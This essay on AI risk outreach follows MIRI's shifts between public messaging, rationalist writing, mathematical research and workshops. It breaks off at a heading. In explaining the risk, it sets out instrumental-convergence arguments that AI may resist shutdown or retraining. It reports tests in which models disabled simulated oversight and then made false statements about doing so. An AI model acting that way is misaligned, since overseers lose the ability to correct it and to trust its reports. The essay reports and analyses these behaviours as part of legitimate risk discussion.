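# Outreach to academic AI researchers versus broad public messaging in AI risk work

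## The audiences, the kinds of outreach and a short history

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Since the 2000s, people who take this possibility seriously have disagreed about whom to persuade of it. Some have wanted to persuade the researchers who build AI, many of whom doubt the danger. Some have preferred intellectuals and people who think about the future of technology, and some have gone to governments and voters. Others would do little persuading and spend the time on research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, comes up often in the debate because it has held most of these views in turn and published its reasons.

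### The claim

The message is that AI systems may become very capable while pursuing goals nobody intended, and may then resist correction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Its developers may have rewarded the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that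 always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Neither failure would matter much if a system's makers could always switch it off and retrain it. The worry that a capable system may have reasons to prevent this rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. The simplest example is staying switched on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of it: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

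*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who reasoned from microeconomics that any efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, keep its goal from changing, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so an intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. Of Omohundro's drives, protecting the goal bears most directly on whether people can correct a system. Bostrom's stock example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Retraining it to want few paperclips would lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to obstruct the retraining.

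Tarsney states the idea mathematically. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can represent this ignorance by drawing the agent's utilities for the possible outcomes at random, favouring no outcome over another. Roughly speaking, a means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to want it. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent bring about any one of *n* others. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so, ties aside, the agent prefers to stay on with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is two-thirds when *n* is 2 and 99% when *n* is 99.

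The illustration is easy because one option offers strictly more choice than the other. In many real decisions, each option opens up different possibilities, and Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options unless we know something about the agent's final goals. He concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about.

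Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, and he wants his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks that AI systems trained on a wide range of human text will understand such competing considerations. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

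A chatbot's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what an agent with the means to act would do. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Those tests are limited evidence too, since the instruction came close to asking for such behavior. Either way, as Thorstad argues, the usefulness of power does not by itself establish that a catastrophe will follow.

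For outreach, it matters that the claim has a weaker and a stronger version. Most listeners will grant that a machine with a job to do has some reason to stay switched on. To conclude that this would lead to disaster, they must also accept that developers cannot be confident of training the tendency out before they release a system, that a system with superhuman abilities would succeed in gaining power, and that the result would be terrible for people. Listeners can reject any of these further claims, and experts disagree about them. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

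Many specialists are barely familiar with the argument for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. It seems that a researcher can be partly persuaded of the idea without knowing the term. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentages are rough.

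### Four audiences

AI researchers in universities and companies decide much of what gets studied and built. A researcher who accepts that AI poses serious risks can change their own work and put students onto the problem, which nobody else can do. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), some researchers had begun to ask by the middle of 2014 what the technical research agenda was and what they and their students could do. Researchers also influence people outside the field, because journalists and legislators who hear an alarming claim about AI will ask them whether it is true.

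Intellectuals and futurists are a looser group of philosophers, scientists from other fields, writers, wealthy donors and enthusiasts for future technology. They cannot redesign an AI system or pass a law, but they can make a strange idea respectable, fund work on it, and sometimes do that work themselves. Respectability matters. When the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge began to speak about AI, MIRI (2013) conceded that they had a university prestige it could not match.

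Policymakers (legislators, officials and their advisers) can fund research, require companies to test their systems and negotiate with other governments. They can also make rules about whether an AI system may, for instance, operate an energy grid or open accounts online. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for these readers and explain that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

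The public, meaning people with no professional link to AI, can vote, write to their representatives, join campaigns and give money. They far outnumber the other groups, but most of their influence on AI depends on those groups, such as legislators and companies, responding to their concerns.

Outreach aimed at one of these audiences can also reach others. MIRI planned to help promote Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and classed this as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph, but it was also on sale to the general public, and a great many people bought it.

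### Kinds of outreach, and what gets in the way

MIRI's *2013 in Review* distinguishes direct from indirect outreach. Direct outreach presents the case for AI risk itself. Indirect outreach spreads ideas that make people more receptive to that case, such as careful reasoning or effective altruism (the movement to use evidence to do as much good as possible). The direct outreach included talks about controlling superintelligent machines, to audiences of 15 to 50 people at places such as Stanford and Facebook. The indirect outreach included a Harry Potter novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. MIRI gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters.

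The reason for approaching the subject indirectly is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener believes and the speaker's conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people habitually underestimate this distance because their ancestors lived in small bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge. If a biologist says that evolution is the simplest explanation, a physicist will recognize this as a strong argument. Someone who has never learned why scientists value simplicity may find the remark interesting but won't understand why the biologist is so confident. A speaker who starts too many steps ahead of the audience will sound crazy to them.

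Cultural distance is the gap in style, vocabulary and standards of evidence between a speaker and an audience. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, thought it might be the larger obstacle between MIRI and other researchers. He said so in a conversation with MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser was not convinced. He kept meeting AI researchers who said human-level AI was 300 years away but who, when he asked, had never considered how growing research effort might affect the date. He thought they were plainly missing steps in the argument. Steinhardt replied that an academic's daily work hardly depends on such dates, and that one could make a good case for safety research without them, by pointing to the harm that badly engineered autonomous systems can do as people come to rely on them.

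They may both have been right, about different researchers, but the two problems need different remedies. A listener who is missing steps in the argument needs a longer explanation, while one who is put off by the manner needs a different manner, and perhaps a shorter explanation that leaves out superintelligence.

A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another group would, even if the other group is better at the task. Whether a group should do outreach therefore depends partly on what else it could be doing. In 2013, MIRI claimed to have a comparative advantage in research on Friendly AI, its early name for an AI that keeps humane goals even as it improves itself.

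### From 2000 to 2026

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to MIRI's review of its 2013 research, by 2006 most of its efforts went into outreach, notably the annual Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. In early 2013 it turned to mathematical research, partly because it doubted that more public outreach would achieve much. Interest widened in 2014, the year Bostrom's book appeared, and MIRI was content to leave most public outreach to the Oxford and Cambridge centres, the Future of Life Institute at MIT and Russell, who was raising the subject with colleagues at AI conferences. Advocates turned to the public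 in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI no longer expected technical work to succeed in time, and in January 2024 it announced that it would probably put policy and communications before research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In 2026 AI risk became a mainstream political subject. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which discusses loss of control at length, appeared that February with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international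 organisations.

### The common question

The disagreement about audiences predates the turn to public messaging. In October 2013, MIRI discussed its strategy with several outsiders, including Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now the head of Anthropic. According to MIRI's published summary (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and take useful action, but Yudkowsky replied that it was hard.

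Knowing how easily people rally would not have told MIRI what to do. If they rally easily, an hour of persuasion may achieve a great deal, or they may be about to rally anyway, in which case the hour is better spent elsewhere. If they rally with difficulty, outreach may be a waste, or it may be scarce work that nobody else will do. The choice depends on marginal value, which is what one more unit of effort adds, given what is already being done. An advocate of lobbying governments and an advocate of quiet work on theorems can agree about how dangerous AI is and how much good the other has done, and still disagree about where the next hour or dollar should go, which is the question all these positions try to answer.

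## The case for spreading the ideas among intellectuals and futurists

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI aimed most of its effort at people who were neither AI researchers nor ordinary voters. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI wrote that its main aim in those years was to establish communities and fields of inquiry concerned with reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and with solving problems well in general. The strategy makes sense if a small number of people must properly understand a strange and difficult argument before it can spread more widely. Those people can explain it accurately to others, and some will give money or do research long before a university or government would.

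### The Singularity Summit

Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a time when machines surpass human intelligence and technology advances extremely fast. In 2006, MIRI founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky (2006) advertised the first one on a futurists' mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. It filled more than 1,800 seats and had a waiting list of another 1,000, according to an account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the event regularly drew over 800 people and had about 25 speakers over two days.

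Few of the talks in the Singularity Summit's first year were about AI risk. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Bostrom's talk on AI and existential risks and Yudkowsky's on the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement by AI), alongside talks on self-driving cars and nanotechnology. A weekend ticket in 2009 cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), and the speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, an expert on anti-ageing science. An observer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, complained that the talks had more technical detail than anyone could absorb in the time, and wondered whether the speakers assumed the audience already knew the basics.

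The best thing about the Summit was probably who came. MIRI credited its outreach, and the Summit in particular, with bringing its mission to thousands of people and greatly enlarging its networks. By 2009 Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000. Tyler Emerson, its director at the time of the first Summit, wrote in an email printed in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that Thiel got involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

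Some of the other consequences were less welcome. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. A conference that MIRI ran partly to warn people about AI had helped one of the leading companies building it to get funding. In a September 2025 lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer" (Gizmodo, *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*). People who pay to hear about exciting new technology may have money and talent, but many of them want that technology to be built.

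### Choosing readers by their interest in reasoning

Muehlhauser thought that early appeals had attracted the wrong audience. In MIRI's review of its 2013 outreach, he recalled that Yudkowsky had spent the institute's first years telling people directly why research on controlling superintelligent machines mattered. This attracted some helpful people, but they came because they were interested in future technology, and that interest did not make them good at following arguments. When Yudkowsky made a basic point, such as the orthogonality thesis, the replies typically resembled "the output of a free association task".

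Yudkowsky began to write for people who wanted to reason better. The Sequences, a long series of essays, explain how people think and how they go wrong, and his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has much the same purpose. Anyone who doesn't care for the subject will soon give up on either, so those who keep reading have shown some patience with argument. In MIRI's experience, these readers were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case for work on AI risk. MIRI also taught reasoning in person through the Center for Applied Rationality, which it later spun off. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the Center and the Summit had done most of MIRI's recent outreach and education.

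Muehlhauser's argument is about how the essays select people, but they were also supposed to teach. If they mostly teach, it would be worth showing them to almost any bright student, but if they mostly select, a mathematics competition might find the same people faster. MIRI had no way to tell which effect was stronger.

Spreading the ideas this way also selects for traits that have little to do with reasoning. According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, LessWrong (the website Yudkowsky founded for discussing these ideas) and a similar blog attracted readers with scientific and technical interests who cared about self-improvement and were suspicious of the academic humanities. Such readers may be well suited to technical alignment research, but they are less obviously suited to persuading academic philosophers or legislators.

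### Passing a difficult idea on intact

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) makes the general case for careful, small-scale outreach. Vaughan wrote it for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, with the movement's own ideas in mind. Fidelity is how accurately an idea is passed on. It depends on how many ideas a medium has room for, how deeply it can treat them, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

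The main example in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. One newspaper-style headline for the idea was "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The careful version filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, because it depends on questions such as who would have taken the job otherwise.

A rough calculation, which is not Vaughan's, illustrates how quickly errors build up. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each step independently has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling. The whole argument then has a 59% chance of being intact after one retelling and a 21% chance after three. If more careful people raise the chance for each step to 99%, the argument has an 86% chance of being intact after three.

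Errors in retelling the argument for AI risk matter a lot, because the distorted versions are much weaker than the original. If someone leaves out instrumental convergence, the listener will suppose that an AI would have to hate people to be dangerous. That sounds like the plot of a film, and a listener who rejects it may think they have rejected the whole argument.

Vaughan combined this with a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who separated people's awareness of an idea from their inclination towards it. Publicity that raises only awareness may win some converts now but reduce the number who could ever be won. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* advises relying less on mass media and more on local groups, meetings in person and careful written research. The Centre adds in a footnote that it concentrates on informing people who are already well disposed, because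 inclination is harder to change than awareness. MIRI had adopted a similar policy after noticing which kinds of people understood Yudkowsky's ideas.

Keeping an idea intact can limit how far it spreads. Vaughan grants that the press articles probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the philosophy paper, and that this can be worth some distortion. The length of the Sequences helps keep their arguments intact but makes them hard to pass on, since a reader who has spent months on them has no two-minute version to give a friend. Advocates also can't keep an idea intact by refusing to talk to newspapers if other people are going to talk about it anyway. The argument for a small audience is therefore strongest when hardly anyone has heard of the idea.

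### What MIRI learned in 2013

MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a private teaching organization, at the end of 2012. The little direct outreach it still did in 2013 went poorly. Its small talks on controlling superintelligence led to some donations at the Effective Altruism Summit, where Muehlhauser thought the audience had fewer steps in the argument left to cover. He knew of no specific benefit from the other talks beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters, which he took as some evidence that there was none. Networking events, where the staff tried several ways of explaining the subject, seemed to have had "negligible value". MIRI also held two events and invited several major journalists to each. About 65 people attended one and 75 the other, but most were close friends of the institute, and neither event led to a major story.

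The website is an apparent exception. Its average monthly visitors rose from 14,843 to 28,613, but the first figure is for the institute's old web address, up to February 2013, and the second is for a new site under a new name from March. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to outreach. Newsletter subscriptions, perhaps a better sign of lasting interest, rose only from 9,152 to 10,024 over the year.

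Muehlhauser was happier with the indirect outreach. He said the research and careers advice that MIRI's Carl Shulman gave the Centre for Effective Altruism had measurable effects on funding for long-term causes. When he saw someone donate or do useful research for the first time, he typically asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI or its friends. The most common first contact was the Harry Potter novel, followed by the Sequences.

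His second clue came from the free paperbacks, which stop in the middle of chapter 17. The online version of that chapter was getting unusually many visits, and he guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were coming to the novel's website after finishing the paperback. Unless people were sharing copies, the rate could not have stayed at 400 a month for long, because these readers would have outnumbered the 2,500 or so copies within seven months.

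MIRI decided to do more indirect outreach in 2014, though it was still collecting data that might change its mind. Its evidence was weaker than it looks. Tracing helpers back to their first contact cannot show how likely the novel was to turn a reader into a helper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read the novel and 30 of them become helpers, while 800 people attend a conference and 8 of them do. The novel is then by far the more common first contact, yet a conference attendee is over 30 times as likely as a reader to become a helper. To choose between them, MIRI would need to know how many people each reached, what each cost, and how many of the helpers would have become interested in AI risk anyway. Muehlhauser also asked only people who had turned up to help, so his method missed those who stayed away because they thought a group promoting Harry Potter stories could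 not be serious.

The novel was cheap to print, but a low rate of success still mattered because writing it took up Yudkowsky's time. He remained on MIRI's payroll while he wrote, and MIRI itself credited him with having done the most to develop the technical side of Friendly AI.

A later survey reached more people but has the same limitation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism and AI safety, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom it expected to have unusually valuable careers. Most were working on, or interested in, ways to improve the long-run future. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the influences that had helped these people most, on a par with whole organizations. Rose also says that the survey consists mainly of success stories.

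Conversation seems to have helped more than reading. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents for the few things that had helped most, and set aside answers too general to classify, particular people got about 30% of the credit and writings about 15%. Open Philanthropy also found, from respondents' life stories, that personal contact was the most common way of first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas. Both results are what one would expect if fidelity matters, since a friend can answer questions. Classes at school and university introduced only about 4% of respondents to the ideas, and Bostrom's work introduced fewer. He seems to have mattered mostly to people who had already met the ideas elsewhere, so counting first contacts is a poor way to measure a book's influence.

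### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

By 2013 the small circle around MIRI and Oxford had worked out a good deal about AI risk, but outsiders found it hard to catch up because much of the thinking existed only in conversation or in old mailing-list archives. MIRI hoped that Bostrom's forthcoming book would help. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit and was writing papers with MIRI's staff, including "Why We Need Friendly AI" with Muehlhauser. His book could also reach people who would not read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

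Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book presented arguments the circle had discussed for years, such as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, to outsiders in one orderly account that other scholars could cite or criticize. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and Bill Gates praised it the next year, which annoyed some AI researchers. The blog *Wait But Why* published a long post based on Bostrom's and Kurzweil's work, and several people in the Open Philanthropy survey first encountered the ideas in that post or another on the blog.

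A blog post can convey only some of a long book, and a tweet almost none of it. But anyone interested or annoyed by the short version could now read the book itself, which they couldn't have done in 2006. This is good evidence for working out an idea among a few people before publicizing it. It is weaker evidence that the Summit or the novel helped, because Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s and might have written the book without either.

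### The community and its critics

The essays also created a community, centred on LessWrong, and some of its members thought it was driving useful people away. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), which a graduate student in pure mathematics posted on LessWrong, is the best-known complaint of this kind. The student had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Yudkowsky had once said, for instance, that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", while another would look out for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky. The student argued that listeners who disliked such remarks came to dislike the whole subject of existential risk, and were less willing to think about it than if they had never heard of him. On this view, donating to MIRI did more harm than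 good.

Shulman accepted that MIRI had done some damage but thought its overall effect was positive. As the student understood him, Michael Vassar, a colleague at the institute, believed that anyone whom such remarks could put off was too irrational to be worth having. This takes the filter argument much too far, because if everyone who leaves is unsuitable by definition, no number of departures can count against the strategy. In any case, three years later MIRI was asking its readers to send it productive mathematicians.

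Some commenters asked whether LessWrong was a cult. One applied two published cult checklists and concluded from both that it probably was. Another used the same lists and concluded that it probably wasn't, pointing out that most members had ignored Yudkowsky's advice to have their bodies frozen after death, and that people who disagreed with him about it received upvotes. The argument took place on LessWrong itself, which is also some evidence that it wasn't a cult.

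Another commenter complained that everyone seemed to expect one man to solve the problem, which is not how other fields treat their open questions. Someone replied that there was no field yet because so few people understood the problem, and that this would visibly improve within ten years, which it did. In 2014 the student added a note to the original post, saying that it had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed and no longer applied.

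Indirect outreach also raises a question of candour. The forum user blakestacey quotes a paper whose author accuses effective altruism of emphasising global poverty to the public and new recruits while its core focuses on AI risk. The criticism partly applies to any group that teaches one thing hoping people will later take up another. MIRI could answer that it described the method openly on its website, though a schoolchild given a free paperback is unlikely to have looked there.

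By the time university groups were bringing in many of effective altruism's new members, some newcomers found the rationalist writings weird or unimportant. *Read the Sequences* replies that many people who do very valuable work came in through the essays or the novel. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey found some support for both sides. Rationalist organizations and writings drew negative reactions more often than others did, even in a sample of people who had stayed, but some of them also ranked among the most helpful. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that LessWrong's influence had clearly declined and that it was bringing in a smaller share of newcomers, while 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, had introduced 17% of new effective altruists in both 2018 and 2019. LessWrong may have already reached most of the people it could, or the movement may have found easier ways to introduce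 itself.

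## The case for doing research and building collaborations instead

By early 2013, MIRI believed that it had done enough outreach and movement-building to make research its main focus. Outreach alone had limited effect, because people who become worried soon ask what there is to work on, and MIRI had few good answers. Research might produce some, and it might also attract specialists whom warnings would not have persuaded.

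### Why mathematics

MIRI could have chosen other kinds of research, such as strategic research, which studies how AI is likely to develop and what people can usefully do about it. MIRI valued this work highly but had found that it gets little traction in universities, because it crosses disciplines, requires speculation, and rests on assumptions that other researchers may not share. A reader may have to accept the orthogonality thesis, a particular philosophical theory of mind, and the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing just one of them could be worth very little.

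Mathematical problems require none of this. Any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and may want to solve it whether or not it seems important to society. MIRI gave the example of a draft result it had just posted online. Within hours, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented.

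The draft, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, came out of a week's work by four people in November 2012. It concerns Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. The four researchers got round this by giving sentences probabilities. They considered a system that has accurate information about its own probabilities, so that whenever P(*s*), the probability it gives to a sentence *s*, lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

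Let *G* be the sentence "P(*G*) is less than one half". If P(*G*) were less than one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to *G*, which is a contradiction. If P(*G*) were more than one half, the system would assign probability 0 to *G*, which is also a contradiction. So P(*G*) must be exactly one half. This value is consistent because the system can compute P(*G*) to any finite precision but not exactly, so it can't determine whether P(*G*) is slightly below one half.

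People can enjoy this argument without having any opinion about AI. It matters for AI because of the problem of self-trust. Suppose an AI will switch on an improved version of itself only if it can prove that the new version's actions will be safe, and the new version will act whenever it proves an action safe. The AI must then show that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI must show that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a system can prove "if I can prove *X*, then *X* is true" only when it can already prove *X*. The AI could still approve a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the one before. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

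MIRI admitted that other parts of Friendly AI, such as working out what people would want if they knew more, were still too confusing to state mathematically. It hoped someone would eventually define them that way, as Claude Shannon did for information.

Muehlhauser also hoped that exceptionally clever people who came for the puzzles would start thinking about strategy as well, and he was recruiting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. Paul Christiano, who worked on the probabilistic logic, had followed roughly this path. He first became interested in using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became one of the strategists Muehlhauser found most useful.

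### The 2013 workshops

MIRI tested the idea with five workshops. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five stayed throughout. The other four lasted a week each, with between 8 and 13 people, and the December one led to seven technical reports. Each began with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems. The participants seem to have enjoyed themselves. First-time attendees gave a median answer of 8.5 when asked how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10.

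According to MIRI, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. Nearly all the participants were under 30, and few had published much. An eminent mathematician had commented on MIRI's work, but that takes only a few minutes, compared with a week for a workshop.

Recruitment among younger people went better. Between June and the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications. It judged 60 promising and had 47 still to assess, and 23 of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before, so the open call brought in roughly a dozen new people. That was a decent result for an institute that ended the year with five full-time staff, only one of them a researcher. MIRI expected to hire two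 workshop participants in the first half of 2014.

Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in its previous 13 years, though he acknowledged that it had not tried to publish much of its progress before. Researchers at the workshops learned about the problems and made some progress together, but fewer than he had hoped continued the work independently.

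His explanation casts doubt on part of the original argument. For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, Muehlhauser could find earlier academic work on something similar. Economists and computer scientists, for instance, had long studied how rational agents might cooperate with others like themselves. One could therefore present many of the problems as ordinary questions in logic or economics, without mentioning Friendly AI. Yet the people who had contributed most thought about the problems in terms of Friendly AI. Someone solving a problem for a mathematics journal could work on a question that looked very close to MIRI's and produce nothing MIRI could use.

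This is easy to believe because a research problem rarely stays as its author stated it. Each partial answer raises several further questions, and the researcher has to choose among them. A mathematician who doesn't know the problem's original purpose will reasonably choose the most elegant one. MIRI could explain the purpose later, as Shulman did with Christiano, but spending 200 hours on explanation is itself a time-consuming form of outreach.

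Nate Soares seems to have taken the opposite route, starting with the motive and learning the mathematics afterwards. He used MIRI's list of recommended courses to improve his mathematics quickly enough to attend a workshop in 2013, and by mid-2015 he was running the institute. If the motive more often comes first, MIRI still needed something like the Sequences to supply it, and the workshops made good use of people whom earlier outreach had found.

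### The October 2013 conversation

Karnofsky began the October 2013 meeting by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. He asked whether MIRI's work would directly improve the outcome of AI and whether MIRI was trying to reach the right people (MIRI 2014, lightly edited transcript).

Steinhardt doubted that MIRI was working on the right problems, and he did not think AI researchers agreed that a system's reasoning about itself was an important topic. Yudkowsky replied that the Löbian obstacle might have a simple solution, or might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, but had always taken him to mean that the obstacle was small, not that it might be no obstacle at all. Steinhardt would rather have studied how an AI with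 unlimited computing power could learn a goal it did not yet know. Yudkowsky could list other problems of that kind, but none that were as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI was therefore choosing problems partly because they would attract people, which risked drawing researchers to problems that don't matter. Yudkowsky hoped that work on the Löbian obstacle would teach researchers something general about self-modifying systems, but called it "kind of sad but still plausible" that the work would not.

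Amodei thought MIRI put too much emphasis on stating problems crisply. He believed that if MIRI explained in plain English what the problem was and why people should care, academics were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take it up. Steinhardt conceded that solving that much first would attract more people, since MIRI would in effect be offering them an easy paper.

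As an example, Yudkowsky then asked for an AI that rewrites itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that stops whenever it reads a 1 in its input. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the difficulty. An AI with a goal has a reason to stay switched on, so even if its code always obeys the button, it may block anyone from pressing it. Steinhardt agreed, but thought that researchers would first have to work out how an AI can represent itself as part of its surroundings. The two men needed a long exchange to agree on what the problem was, even though Steinhardt already knew the field, which supports Yudkowsky's view on this point.

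Karnofsky would have postponed much of the theory. He expected the hardest questions to become easier once researchers had more advanced AI systems to experiment on. Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be too little time. He also said in passing that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt corrected him, saying that "neural networks are the hottest thing around". Today's leading systems are neural networks, and proofs about agents that reason in formal logic have had little influence on how companies build them. Yudkowsky was more accurate about developers when he said that they focus on making an algorithm work and only then on understanding it, which is still largely true.

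The other complaint was about who should do the work. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it had to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. He wanted MIRI to try to attract the AI researchers Steinhardt knew, rather than whichever academics would listen. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

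Yudkowsky replied that newcomers to Friendly AI invent schemes without asking how they could fail, a question anyone in computer security would ask. Karnofsky suspected that this was because they didn't take the subject seriously yet. He argued that academics lacked cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem by how much it matters. If MIRI could get good academics to work on the problem for any reason, they would criticize one another's ideas as they do everywhere else. Amodei added that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, because every example of the failing came from Friendly AI, a field that hardly existed. Yudkowsky said that he would believe in other people's ability when he saw it.

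The argument puzzled Muehlhauser, since he spent much of his working life trying to interest academics. He thought the real disagreement might be about secrecy. String theorists publish nearly everything, but MIRI might not want to, because research on building a safe AI could help someone else build an unsafe one.

Steinhardt also pointed out a tradeoff between research and outreach. Safety methods that must be part of an AI's design from the beginning take less technical work, but they require much more outreach to persuade whoever builds advanced AI to adopt them early. With more technical work, researchers might find methods that developers could add later. This is perhaps the best argument for research over outreach, because developers need much less persuasion to adopt a method that fits the systems they are already building.

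Yudkowsky could not use this argument. He had never had much hope of approaching a project that was about to destroy the world and giving it a set of results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to be careful from the start. In Steinhardt's view, Yudkowsky's position called for a lot of outreach to AI developers, unless MIRI or a like-minded group built the AI itself.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

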